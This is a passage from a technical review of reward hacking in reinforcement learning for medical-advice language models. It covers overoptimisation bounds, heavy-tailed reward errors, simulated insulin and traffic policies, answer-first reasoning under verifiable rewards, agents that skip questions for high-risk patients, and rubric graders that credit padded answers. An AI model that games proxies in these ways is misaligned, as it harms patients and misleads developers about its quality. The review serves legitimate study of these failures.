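where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit, so K should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but only doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. By this formula, the larger dataset supports about twice the divergence and a gain about 40% larger.

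The experimental results fit the formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The formula also implies that when few comparisons are relevant to a rare condition, the reward supports very little movement away from the pre-trained model for patients who have it. This is a problem because the developer normally sets one KL penalty for all patients.

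These curves apply to advice better than the other results in this section because they come from language models answering ordinary requests. But both studies used another reward model as the ground truth, and Aouad's team selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy. Other researchers have found the same divergence when using medical checklists or user satisfaction as the reward.

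### When a KL penalty is not enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

A policy can raise its average reward by very occasionally giving a hugely overrated answer. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's answers is overrated by at least 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least one point of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.006. If one answer in a trillion is overrated by a million points, giving such answers once in a million times also adds a point, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00001.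 The policy can raise its average reward by any amount this way for almost no penalty, while nearly all its answers are no better than before.

If the chance of an error shrinks exponentially with its size, the same manoeuvre adds about 1 unit of KL divergence for each point of reward gained, however large the error, so the penalty discourages it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

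Existing reward models seem to fall into the safe case. The team examined scores from two of them, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly near-normal distributions. They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of answers would have required more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the errors probably aren't independent of the true value, so the positive theorem doesn't strictly apply either.

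Whether this failure can affect a model that gives advice depends on the reward's range. A mark for a correct diagnosis or a checklist score between 0 and 1 is bounded, which rules the failure out. A reward measured in money, such as the simulated profit from a financial recommendation, has no natural upper limit and deserves more suspicion. Capping the reward removes this danger but doesn't correct for anything the reward leaves out, as in the painkiller example, where the reward never exceeded 5 points.

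### Traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations

In a simulator, researchers can compute both the proxy and the true objective for every decision. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies for simulations of traffic, COVID policy and insulin dosing, and for one Atari game. They varied the size of the policy by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the policy grew, the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those five the policy's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

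In one traffic example, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was high average speed. Small policies merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones kept their car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the far more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the people on the slip road never completed their commute.

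In the pandemic task, the policy raised, lowered or kept the level of social restrictions. The proxy counted public health and economic health, and the true objective also counted political cost. Larger policies brought in restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan's team treats this as a failure because governments lose political support when they impose restrictions before the public can see an outbreak, but a public health official might well prefer the larger policy.

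A policy chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy was health risk, and the true objective was the expected cost to a patient with little money, including hospital visits. Larger policies reduced the risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, a policy has to prevent about one visit for every 4,200 extra units to break even.

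Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same three kinds of simulation but swapped the roles of true objective and proxy in the insulin one. The true objective was the patient's health risk, and the proxy prioritised the cost of insulin. The optimised policy spent less on insulin but scored about eight times worse on the true objective than the policy it started from. Each study's "true" objective was a modelling choice rather than a fact about diabetes, but both studies show that a consideration missing from the reward can suffer as the policy improves at everything else.

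Pan's policies appear to have learned from scratch, since the paper describes no imitation stage. Laidlaw's policies first learned to imitate sensible behaviour: a standard model of human driving, an established insulin controller, and a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies for the pandemic. The reward and the goal still diverged, which matters for language models because they too start reward training with reasonable behaviour.

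It is less clear that the effect of model size carries over to language models. Gao's team compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This doesn't flatly contradict Pan's results, because two sizes cover a narrow range and a policy must be capable enough to find a loophole before size can matter. Pan's simulated policies were also tiny networks that controlled a car or a pump and had no medical knowledge, so the eightfold figure can't be used as a forecast for a medical chatbot.

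### Correlated proxies

Checking before training that the proxy agrees with the true objective doesn't rule out reward hacking. Pan's team found that most of their proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, including some that led to hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues built this correlation into their definition of a proxy, which is a reward that correlates with the true one across the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the starting policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is less strict than Skalse's definition, since a policy that ends up mediocre but better than before doesn't count as reward hacking.

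A reward can correlate highly with the true value of an answer and still omit a serious harm. Suppose a harm occurs in one answer in 1,000 and lowers its true value by ten times the standard deviation of everything else that matters. If the harm is independent of the rest, a reward that omits only this harm still has a correlation of 0.95 with the true value.

The team's theorem turns correlation into a guarantee. Write r for the correlation and measure both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy. Then

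true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² (chi-squared) is a measure of how far the new policy has moved. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and χ² = 0.25, the true gain is at least 0.125. With r = 0.5 the right-hand side is negative, and the theorem no longer promises any improvement.

The proposed remedy is to maximise the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², which differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, it penalises making rare things common more heavily. Raising the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 10% adds 4.5 times as much KL as raising that of another answer from 40% to 60%, but 7.7 times as much √χ². Second, it applies to the policy's occupancy, meaning how often the policy reaches each situation, whereas the usual penalty applies only to its choice of action within a situation. In the insulin simulation, a policy can stay close to the original's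 actions by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, yet glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw's team tested the remedy with five training runs per setting. The table gives median true rewards, with the insulin and traffic figures in thousands. Higher (less negative) rewards are better.

| Setting | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
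|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The remedy captured most of the possible improvement in the insulin and traffic simulations, but only about a sixth of it in the pandemic one. These results are also best cases, because the table uses the penalty weight that gave each method the highest true reward, and a developer who could see the true reward would not need a proxy. The theory suggests a weight, but that weight depends on r, so somebody still has to measure the true objective on a sample of cases. The theorem also applies only to policies that stay within situations and actions that the starting policy sometimes produces, so it gives no guarantee for a treatment that the original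 model never recommends.

For a chatbot that gives one answer to one question, penalising occupancy is the same as penalising answers, so the remedy reduces to replacing KL with χ². This improved the score only slightly, from 16.81 to 16.94, and the KL runs varied by more than that between repeats. This test also used a larger reward model in place of human judgment. The team didn't train a policy directly on the larger model because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

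The distinction matters more when a model gives advice repeatedly. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that the transitions in text generation are deterministic, because each new token is added to the ones before. A patient who follows advice for six months is much less predictable, and each visit depends partly on what the model recommended at the last one. Small changes could then add up, as they did with insulin. But to apply the occupancy penalty, the developer has to run both the old and the new policy and compare where they lead. That is easy in a simulator, but with real patients it would mean trying the new policy before anyone knows whether it is safe.

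## Rewarding the final decision: checkable answers and simulated patients

The reward models in the overoptimisation experiments learned only imperfectly what counts as a good answer. A developer can avoid such errors with a verifiable reward, which a fixed program computes. For a medical decision, the program usually compares the model's answer with a reference, such as the diagnosis in the hospital record. It can also check the answer against rules, such as a table of known drug interactions, or run it in a simulator that stores the patient's true condition and a value for every action.

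A fixed check always gives the same decision the same score. But it often scores only the decision, so a model that examined the evidence gets no more reward than one that guessed correctly.

### Exam answers without reasoning

*Med-RLVR* (2025) describes a simple case in which a 3-billion-parameter base model was rewarded for matching the answer key on multiple-choice medical questions. The model learned the task and went through distinct stages. At first it did not keep to the requested format, but it learned to follow it and to reason more concisely. Then it began to open its reasoning with the answer ("The correct answer is C") and justify the letter afterwards. Later it put its reasoning outside the part of the response reserved for it.

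Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, penalise both habits:

reward = correctness − 0.5 × leak penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for an answer that is wrong in both respects. The leak penalty is based on how closely the reasoning resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". Software scores the resemblance on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, and the penalty equals that score if it exceeds a threshold. If the resemblance is 0.8, a leaked right answer gets a reward of 0.6 instead of 1. However, a model that doesn't reason but avoids the stock phrases still gets the full 1 for a right answer. The structure penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning begins.

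The results were mixed. A small Qwen model trained with the penalties broke the format rules on 5% of exam questions, compared with 23% for a version trained without the penalties, and its accuracy was 40% rather than 34%. On health questions from a different benchmark, violations fell from 45% to 20% and accuracy stayed at 19%. A small Llama model also improved slightly on the exam questions, but on the other benchmark its violations rose from 32% to 36% and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Each test had only 200 questions. The team also counted violations with the same phrase and word-count detectors that set the penalties, so a lower count doesn't establish that the models reasoned more.

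### Ordering tests at a price

Unlike someone answering an exam question that supplies all the relevant facts, a doctor has to decide which facts to obtain. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make that choice too. They used the records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis.

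Their system, LA-CDM, starts with the patient's history. The model first names the likeliest of the four conditions and states its confidence. In a second role, it then either orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. If it orders a test, the software adds the result from the patient's record and the cycle repeats. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to form hypotheses, and a separate reward trains the stated confidence. The reward for choosing tests is

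reward = diagnosis score − total cost of the tests ordered

The diagnosis score is a fixed positive number for a correct diagnosis and a fixed negative number for a wrong one, with a penalty for malformed output. Test costs come from a hospital's price list, scaled so that ordering every test would use up the whole reward for a correct diagnosis. A CT scan ($1,306) deducts about 13% of that reward, an MRI scan ($4,866) about 49% and a complete blood count ($71) less than 1%. If a wrong diagnosis loses as much as a correct one earns, a CT scan is worth ordering when it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least about 7 percentage points, and an MRI scan when it raises it by at least about 25. These thresholds depend only on price, so they don't account for the radiation from a CT scan or for some misdiagnoses being more dangerous than others.

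Training raised average accuracy across the four conditions from 64.5% to 81.3% and cut the average cost of tests from $1,522 to $1,296 per patient. A model that received every available result at once reached 92.8%, with tests costing $3,793. When the team left out the cost term, accuracy was 82.3% and tests cost $1,428. The cost term therefore saved about $130 per patient, and the one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance in a test set of about 240 patients.

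When the team made the complete blood count extremely expensive, the model's use of the test fell from 19.2% of cases to 2.5%, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false diagnoses, fell from 84.1 to 81.9. A developer who sets one price too high can therefore cause the model to skip a useful test.

The records contain only the tests that doctors ordered. If the model requests another one, the software returns a message that it is unavailable. As Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge, the model can learn to skip unnecessary tests but cannot discover a better strategy than the doctors' own. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) addresses this by having a second model generate a plausible result for any examination the diagnostic agent requests. The agent can then try any examination, but an unrealistic result could teach it to order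 the wrong test.

### Prescribing drug by drug

A prescription for a seriously ill patient can contain more than 20 drugs, and a single score for the whole list doesn't tell the model which of them were good choices. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation*, therefore score the list again after every change. Their system, FLAME, uses a classifier to draw up a first list, and then a language model adds or removes one drug at a time. The score of a list is

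overlap with the doctor's list − α × share of drug pairs that interact − 0.5 × share of invalid drugs

The overlap is the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Invalid drugs are those outside the permitted set. α sets the weight of interactions, and the reward for each change to the list is the resulting change in score.

Suppose the doctor prescribed drugs A, B, C and D, and the model's list so far is A, B and E. The overlap is 2/5. Adding C raises it to 3/5, so the reward for adding C is 0.2. But if C interacts with one of the three drugs already on the list, the share of interacting pairs rises from zero to 1/6. With α = 2, the penalty is 2 × 1/6, or about 0.33, so the net reward for adding C is −0.13 even though the doctor prescribed it. A hospital could use α to set how far the model departs from its doctors' prescribing habits to avoid interactions. The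 team trained versions with α values from 0 to 50.

The rewards for the individual changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, so a policy that maximises their sum also produces the best final list. The team proves this with a standard theorem on reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards. However, the proof doesn't fully cover the training rule they used, because that rule credits each drug with the score of the whole list and its own immediate effect, but gives it no specific credit for later improvements it makes possible.

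Scoring each drug made little difference. FLAME's lists had an average overlap of 0.484 with the doctors' lists, compared with 0.470 for the best earlier system. The editing model reached 0.479 with supervised fine-tuning alone and 0.481 with ordinary GRPO. In total, reward training added about 0.005, and roughly half of that came from scoring each drug.

The doctors' prescriptions raise doubts about both parts of this reward, the agreement with doctors and the penalty for interactions. In the intensive-care records, 13.7% of the drug pairs that doctors prescribed together have a known interaction. The later version of *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* reports nearly the same rate, 13.4%, for the classifier trained to imitate those prescriptions. Rewarding agreement with doctors therefore reproduces the interactions in their prescriptions. But the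 average patient's list of 23 drugs contains 253 pairs, so it would include about 35 interactions, and doctors presumably accepted many of them knowingly. The interaction table records only whether a pair interacts, so the penalty is the same whether the pair requires an extra blood test or could kill the patient.

### Right conclusions from the wrong evidence

Sometimes the developer also has a record of how experts reached their decision and can reward the process as well as the outcome. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a clinical genetics task, judging how strongly published experiments link a gene to a disease. A supervisor model reads the abstracts and decides which articles to send to each of six specialist models, which each look for one type of evidence. The supervisor then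 gives a verdict on a five-step scale from "no known relationship" to "definitive".

The outcome reward is 4 for matching the experts' verdict and falls by 2 for each step away from it. The process reward is based on how well the supervisor's requests match those that would have found the experts' evidence. If s is the F1 score of the requests (1 for exactly the right ones, 0 for none of them), the process reward is 8s³ − 4, minus a small penalty for malformed requests. Cubing s keeps partial credit low, so s = 0.5 gives −3. The combined reward weights outcome and process equally.

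With the outcome reward alone, a 4-billion-parameter supervisor raised the system's accuracy from 19.5% to 73.2%, but the F1 score for the evidence behind the verdicts fell from 0.42 to 0.39. With the combined reward, accuracy was again 73.2% and the evidence score rose to 0.52. The difference in evidence scores was larger with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 0.35 to 0.18 under the outcome reward but rose to 0.50 under the combined reward. Its accuracy was slightly lower with the combined reward (75.0%) than with the outcome reward (78.6%). Verdicts can therefore become much more accurate while the use of evidence gets worse. Adding the process reward reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all here, but it requires experts to annotate the evidence in every training case, and few medical tasks have such annotations.

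### An experiment with a known best policy

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, avoid the gaps in real records by inventing the patients. They trained MedGemma-4B, an open medical model with 4 billion parameters, on three simulated tasks:

- **Refill triage:** decide whether to approve, modify, deny or escalate a request for more of a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller.
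- **Diagnostics:** decide how urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain.
- **Titration:** choose no, reduced or full treatment with an anticoagulant, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding.

Each patient has a hidden condition and a set of yes-or-no findings, such as whether an ECG shows signs of a heart attack. The model can ask about one finding at a time and then commits to an action. The reward for the whole dialogue is

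reward = U(condition, action) − 0.03 × number of questions

where U is a table of values that the researchers wrote. For one patient with an abdominal emergency, asking four questions and then starting emergency treatment earns 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83. Asking one question and admitting the patient earns only 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17.

Because the researchers know every probability in the simulator, they can calculate the policy that earns the most reward on average. In diagnostics, this policy asks 3.9 questions per patient. They trained the model on 300 simulated patients for 60 steps, then tested it on 60 new patients, sampling 12 dialogues for each. The table gives the diagnostics results, scored with the reward above. A case counts as solved if at least one of its 12 dialogues came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward.

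| Training | Average value | High-risk value | High-risk cases solved | Moderate-risk cases solved | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 50% | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 33% | 38% | 1.8 |
| Information-gain reward added | 0.313 | 0.157 | 50% | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate questioning phase, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 100% | 63% | 4.4 |
| Separate questioning phase, step 60 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 50% | 74% | 5.0 |

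With the outcome reward alone, the average value rose from 0.251 to 0.285. The model asked 0.7 fewer questions on average, which added about 0.02, or roughly 60% of the improvement. The value in high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. For the patient with the abdominal emergency, the trained model's most common response, in 6 of 12 dialogues, was to ask one question and admit the patient. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the decline in high-risk cases, because only 2 of the 60 test patients were high-risk and their losses lowered the average by 0.002.

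Those two patients are also too few to show that the training harms high-risk patients in general. The fall from 50% to 33% means that, in one of three training runs, the trained model failed the only high-risk case the untrained model could solve.

The best policy for this reward asks nearly four questions and treats the abdominal emergency correctly, but training reached an easier improvement and stopped well short of that policy. The reward was therefore not the problem here, although it was in the case of the painkiller that damaged the kidneys.

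The GRPO formula suggests one reason. If all eight rollouts for a patient end in the same action, their rewards differ only by the penalty for asking questions. Suppose four of them ask one question and four ask two. The rewards differ by just 0.03, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this into advantages of +1 and −1. A group split evenly between the right treatment and the wrong one would get the same advantages. Groups in which every rollout ends in the same action therefore push the model towards fewer questions, whatever the patient's condition. The model becomes more likely to choose emergency treatment only when, in a rollout for a high-risk patient, it happens to collect several findings and then acts on them.

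### Rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty

Murphy and Saenz then added a reward for information. Given the answers so far, their simulator can calculate the probability p of each hidden condition. The uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p log p

which is zero when one condition is certain. The training reward becomes

U(condition, action) − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × Σ(H before each answer − H after it)

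Suppose a patient starts with a 60% chance of no serious condition, 30% of a moderate one and 10% of an emergency. The uncertainty is 0.90. If a reassuring answer changes these chances to 80%, 17% and 3%, the uncertainty falls to 0.58. With λ = 0.2, the reward for the answer is 0.06, twice the penalty for asking the question.

An alarming answer might instead move them to 20%, 40% and 40%. The uncertainty then rises to 1.05, and the model loses 0.03 on top of the penalty for asking the question, even though it has learned something important. It can recover the loss only by asking more questions until the uncertainty falls. Murphy and Saenz point out that the model is rewarded for certainty whether or not the answer affects the decision, and suggest rewarding the chance that an answer changes the best action.

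The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, leaving the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the decision. The extra reward is therefore a bonus for being sure at the end. The model still receives one score for the whole dialogue, which doesn't show which question helped. FLAME's intermediate rewards cancel in the same way, but they add up to the score of the final list, which is what the developer wants to maximise. The bonus for certainty adds a second goal and can change which policy is best.

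In diagnostics, the bonus raised the average value from 0.285 to 0.313, but this difference is uncertain because the ranges of the three runs overlap. The increase in solved moderate-risk cases, from 38% to 67%, is better evidence because the test set had 35 such patients. The model made better use of its questions but still asked too few, 2.1 compared with about twice as many for the best policy.

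The right size for the bonus depends on the task. In titration, a useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33, so λ has to be at least 0.09 for the bonus to cover the 0.03 that the question costs. The results fit this calculation:

| Titration training | Questions | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | −0.022 |
| λ = 0 (outcome reward only) | 1.4 | −0.012 |
| λ = 0.03 | 1.2 | −0.010 |
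| λ = 0.1 | 2.7 | −0.036 |
| λ = 0.2 | 4.1 | −0.091 |

The best policy asks 2.8 questions. The model trained with λ = 0.1 asked about that many, and the one trained with λ = 0.2 asked far too many. Yet the λ = 0.1 model scored worse than the model that asked only 1.4. The best policy beats the best fixed treatment by only 0.075, compared with 0.161 in diagnostics, so questions have limited value in this task.

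The outcome-only model did better than the untrained one on the six patients with a high risk of clots, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.40. Murphy and Saenz classify this as exploiting the reward because the model chose treatment aggressively on little information. This is plausible because a policy that leans towards full doses would do well on these patients whatever it knew about them. But since the score improved, their classification depends on how the model reached its decisions.

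A third method splits the dialogue into two phases. In the first, the model may only ask questions, and it earns reward for findings that reveal the hidden condition. In the second, it chooses an action based on what it has found. At step 40 this model solved both high-risk diagnostics cases, but it kept questioning patients who had nothing seriously wrong, and the share of low-risk cases it solved fell from 48% to 4%. By step 60 the advantage in high-risk cases had disappeared and the model was asking 5.0 questions. The researchers chose step 40 by looking at the test results, which makes its figures optimistic.

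### When supervised training comes first

Most developers would run supervised fine-tuning before reward training, and Murphy and Saenz did so for refill triage. They used example dialogues to teach the model to check for dangers before deciding. The model then asked more questions, 2.8 instead of 2.2, and its value in high-risk cases rose from 0.151 to 0.195. But its average value fell from 0.386 to 0.318, largely because it investigated low-risk patients too much.

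Training with the outcome reward then raised the average to 0.431 and cut the number of questions to 1.3. The high-risk value dropped to 0.032, well below its level before any training. The information bonus protected the high-risk value at an early checkpoint (0.205), but the value had fallen to 0.043 by the end of training.

The share of solved cases did not show this loss, because after both kinds of reward training the model still solved each of the seven high-risk cases in at least one of 12 attempts. Like pass@k, this measure overstates how well the model would serve a patient who asks once.

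The researchers also tested whether reward training could repair a gap in the supervised examples. When they removed every high-risk example from the diagnostics data, the resulting model never proposed emergency treatment, so reward training had no such proposals to reinforce. They then kept 30% of the high-risk examples and tried to repair the resulting model. That model proposed emergency treatment in 21% of sampled dialogues and solved each of 14 high-risk test cases in at least one of 12 attempts. But its typical response to these patients was poor, with a value of −0.285, compared with an average of 0.337 over all 200 test patients.

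Neither of the two methods tested made the model produce the right behaviour more often, although the task seems ideal for reward training because the model already produces that behaviour sometimes. With the information bonus, the high-risk value rose to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases the model could solve fell from 100% to 14%. With the separate questioning phase, the high-risk value rose to 0.040, but the share of high-risk cases it could solve fell to 36%, and the share of low-risk cases solved fell from 92% to 16%. Both methods also lowered the overall average. The models made fewer of the worst mistakes but rarely followed the right procedure. One likely obstacle is the small number of examples. If the training patients had the same mix as the test patients, only about 20 of the 300 were high-risk.

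Every result in this study comes from a single training run, except the comparison between the outcome reward and the information bonus in diagnostics. The simulated patients always answer correctly, and no clinical experts have validated the table of values. Still, in both diagnostics and refill triage, the average rose as the model asked fewer questions and did worse in high-risk cases. Seeing this pattern in both tasks makes it more credible than any single figure, though it may not hold for larger models or longer training.

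A much larger project had better results. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on 57,000 simulated cases, with up to 60 messages per consultation. Some of the simulated patients were deliberately difficult. In tests with such patients, the trained model missed 31% fewer warning signs than the original, and its diagnostic accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. The reward covered the diagnosis, the completeness of the questioning and the quality of the treatment plan, with penalties for safety failures. The results are consistent with Murphy and Saenz's view that the reward should cover the procedure. But the two projects also differ in model size and number of cases, so it is unclear which difference led to the better results. The larger project also used an automated grader applying a rubric, instead of a fixed check, to set the reward.

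### Which parts of a decision a program can check

Other projects also use a language model as a judge where no fixed check exists. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a model for placing the correct diagnosis high on its list and for proposing examinations that fit the diagnoses. A more capable language model judges the fit. *ProMed* (2025) rewards questions by how many new facts about the patient they establish, weighted by importance, and uses a language model to decide which facts the answers support. These methods don't need a simulator's exact probabilities, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

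Murphy and Saenz suggest keeping fixed checks for dose calculations, contraindications, drug interactions, monitoring requirements and whether the model has gathered the minimum information. They would use human judgement for communication, expressions of uncertainty and trade-offs that depend on the patient's preferences.

For the 74-year-old who wants more ramipril, a program could check whether the model looked up the last kidney test, recognised that it was 14 months old, checked the other medicines for interactions and kept any new dose within the permitted range. It could not determine from the record alone whether to refuse the request until the patient has a blood test or to supply 30 days' worth in the meantime. That depends on how likely the patient is to come in for the test, and on how to weigh a month without treatment against a month of possible kidney damage. A simulator could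 score the two options only after somebody had assigned numbers to that likelihood and to the two harms.

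## Rewarding answers that satisfy a written checklist

When no program can check an answer, a developer can have a language model, the grader, mark it against a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, and the grader decides whether the answer meets it, yes or no. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

reward = weights of the criteria met ÷ total weight

Some rubrics also list things an answer should not do, and one common formula subtracts points when an answer does them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that adds points when an answer avoids them, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

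Suppose someone writes that their father's speech is slurred and his right arm has gone weak, both signs of a stroke. A three-sentence answer tells them to call an ambulance, while a two-page answer never mentions one.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | yes | no |
| States that this may be a stroke | 6 | yes | yes |
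| Lists other warning signs | 4 | no | yes |
| Explains which tests doctors may do | 4 | no | yes |
| Gives advice on diet and blood pressure | 3 | no | yes |
| Uses plain language | 3 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | 30 | **0.63** | **0.67** |

The long answer loses 10 points for not mentioning an ambulance and gains 11 for covering warning signs, tests and diet. The margin is small, but in a group of four long and four short answers, GRPO would still give each long answer an advantage of +1 and each short answer −1.

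### Where the rubrics come from

The best-known medical rubrics are those in HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2025. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of its conversations. In one conversation, an emergency physician asks about new resuscitation guidelines. An answer earns 10 points for the correct depth of chest compressions and 7 for the correct ventilation rate. Other criteria deduct points for errors such as false statements.

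HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations and concern the decision more than the details. One requires an answer to state an emergency referral clearly and prominently.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built PRBench, a collection of expert-written rubrics for professional reasoning in law and finance. None of the training experiments below used it, so the evidence on the effects of training a model against a high-stakes rubric comes from medicine.

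Training takes thousands of prompts, and few projects can pay physicians to write a rubric for each. Three of the five studies below trained models on RubricHub, a dataset in which language models wrote the criteria. Its medical part has about 12,500 training prompts, typically with 20 to 30 criteria each.

### When the grader credits what is not there

Mahmoud's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on RubricHub's medical prompts, changing only the grader. One run used GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. To find the graders' errors, the team had three leading models from different companies mark the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference models rejected.

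With the weak grader, the share of apparent new progress that existed only in the grader's verdicts rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The shares were higher on science prompts, rising from 63% to 75% with the weak grader and ranging from 19% to 28% with the strong one. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, didn't help. Under the weak grader, their share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

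The two graders differed much less before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria and the strong one about 5%. Over the training runs in both subjects, the weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. Testing graders on ordinary answers can therefore understate the benefit of a better grader, because training makes misjudged answers more common.

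HealthBench scores from a different grader confirm that training with the weak grader went wrong. That model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while the model trained with the strong grader reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, if a criterion required an answer to recommend an ambulance and warn against driving, the grader might give full credit for the ambulance alone. In 35%, the grader inferred something the answer never stated, such as a recommendation for emergency care when the answer only called the father's symptoms "serious". In the other 29%, the grader accepted too loose a match. A general paragraph about strokes, for example, might earn the points for stating that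 the father's symptoms could be a stroke.

The mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both graders, so the stronger one seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. A developer could try to prevent the first kind by splitting compound criteria, but this would also create more small items for a model to score points on.

### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Marking every answer with three leading models is expensive, so the team looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the model's instructions and sampled ten answers per question. They then measured how probable those answers were under the same model, with the rubric and without it:

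gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same kind of answer when it can't see the rubric as when it can.

In each of the four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the reference models' score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the reference score had peaked, so it didn't indicate when to stop. A developer who tracked the gap would have stopped training at about the right time without paying for an outside grader.

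In the same experiment, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 when graded by the reference models with the rubric in its instructions, and 0.25 without the rubric. Training against the weak grader never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already satisfy most criteria if it knew them, so training had to teach it to guess them.

However, the gap measures progress towards satisfying the rubric, so it cannot show whether the rubric itself is flawed. With the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but the resulting medical model still had a serious problem.

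### When an answer meets the checklist and is still worse

The team had the three reference models compare answers from before and after training with the strong grader. With the rubric, the reference models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without it they chose the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their safety score barely changed.

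Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out. About 90% of the weight in their sample rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only about 9% rewards it for being correct or for avoiding something. An extra claim can so earn points, and usually loses none if it is false. During training, the answers nearly tripled in length and the number of incorrect claims rose. The team presents this as a correlation because they did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

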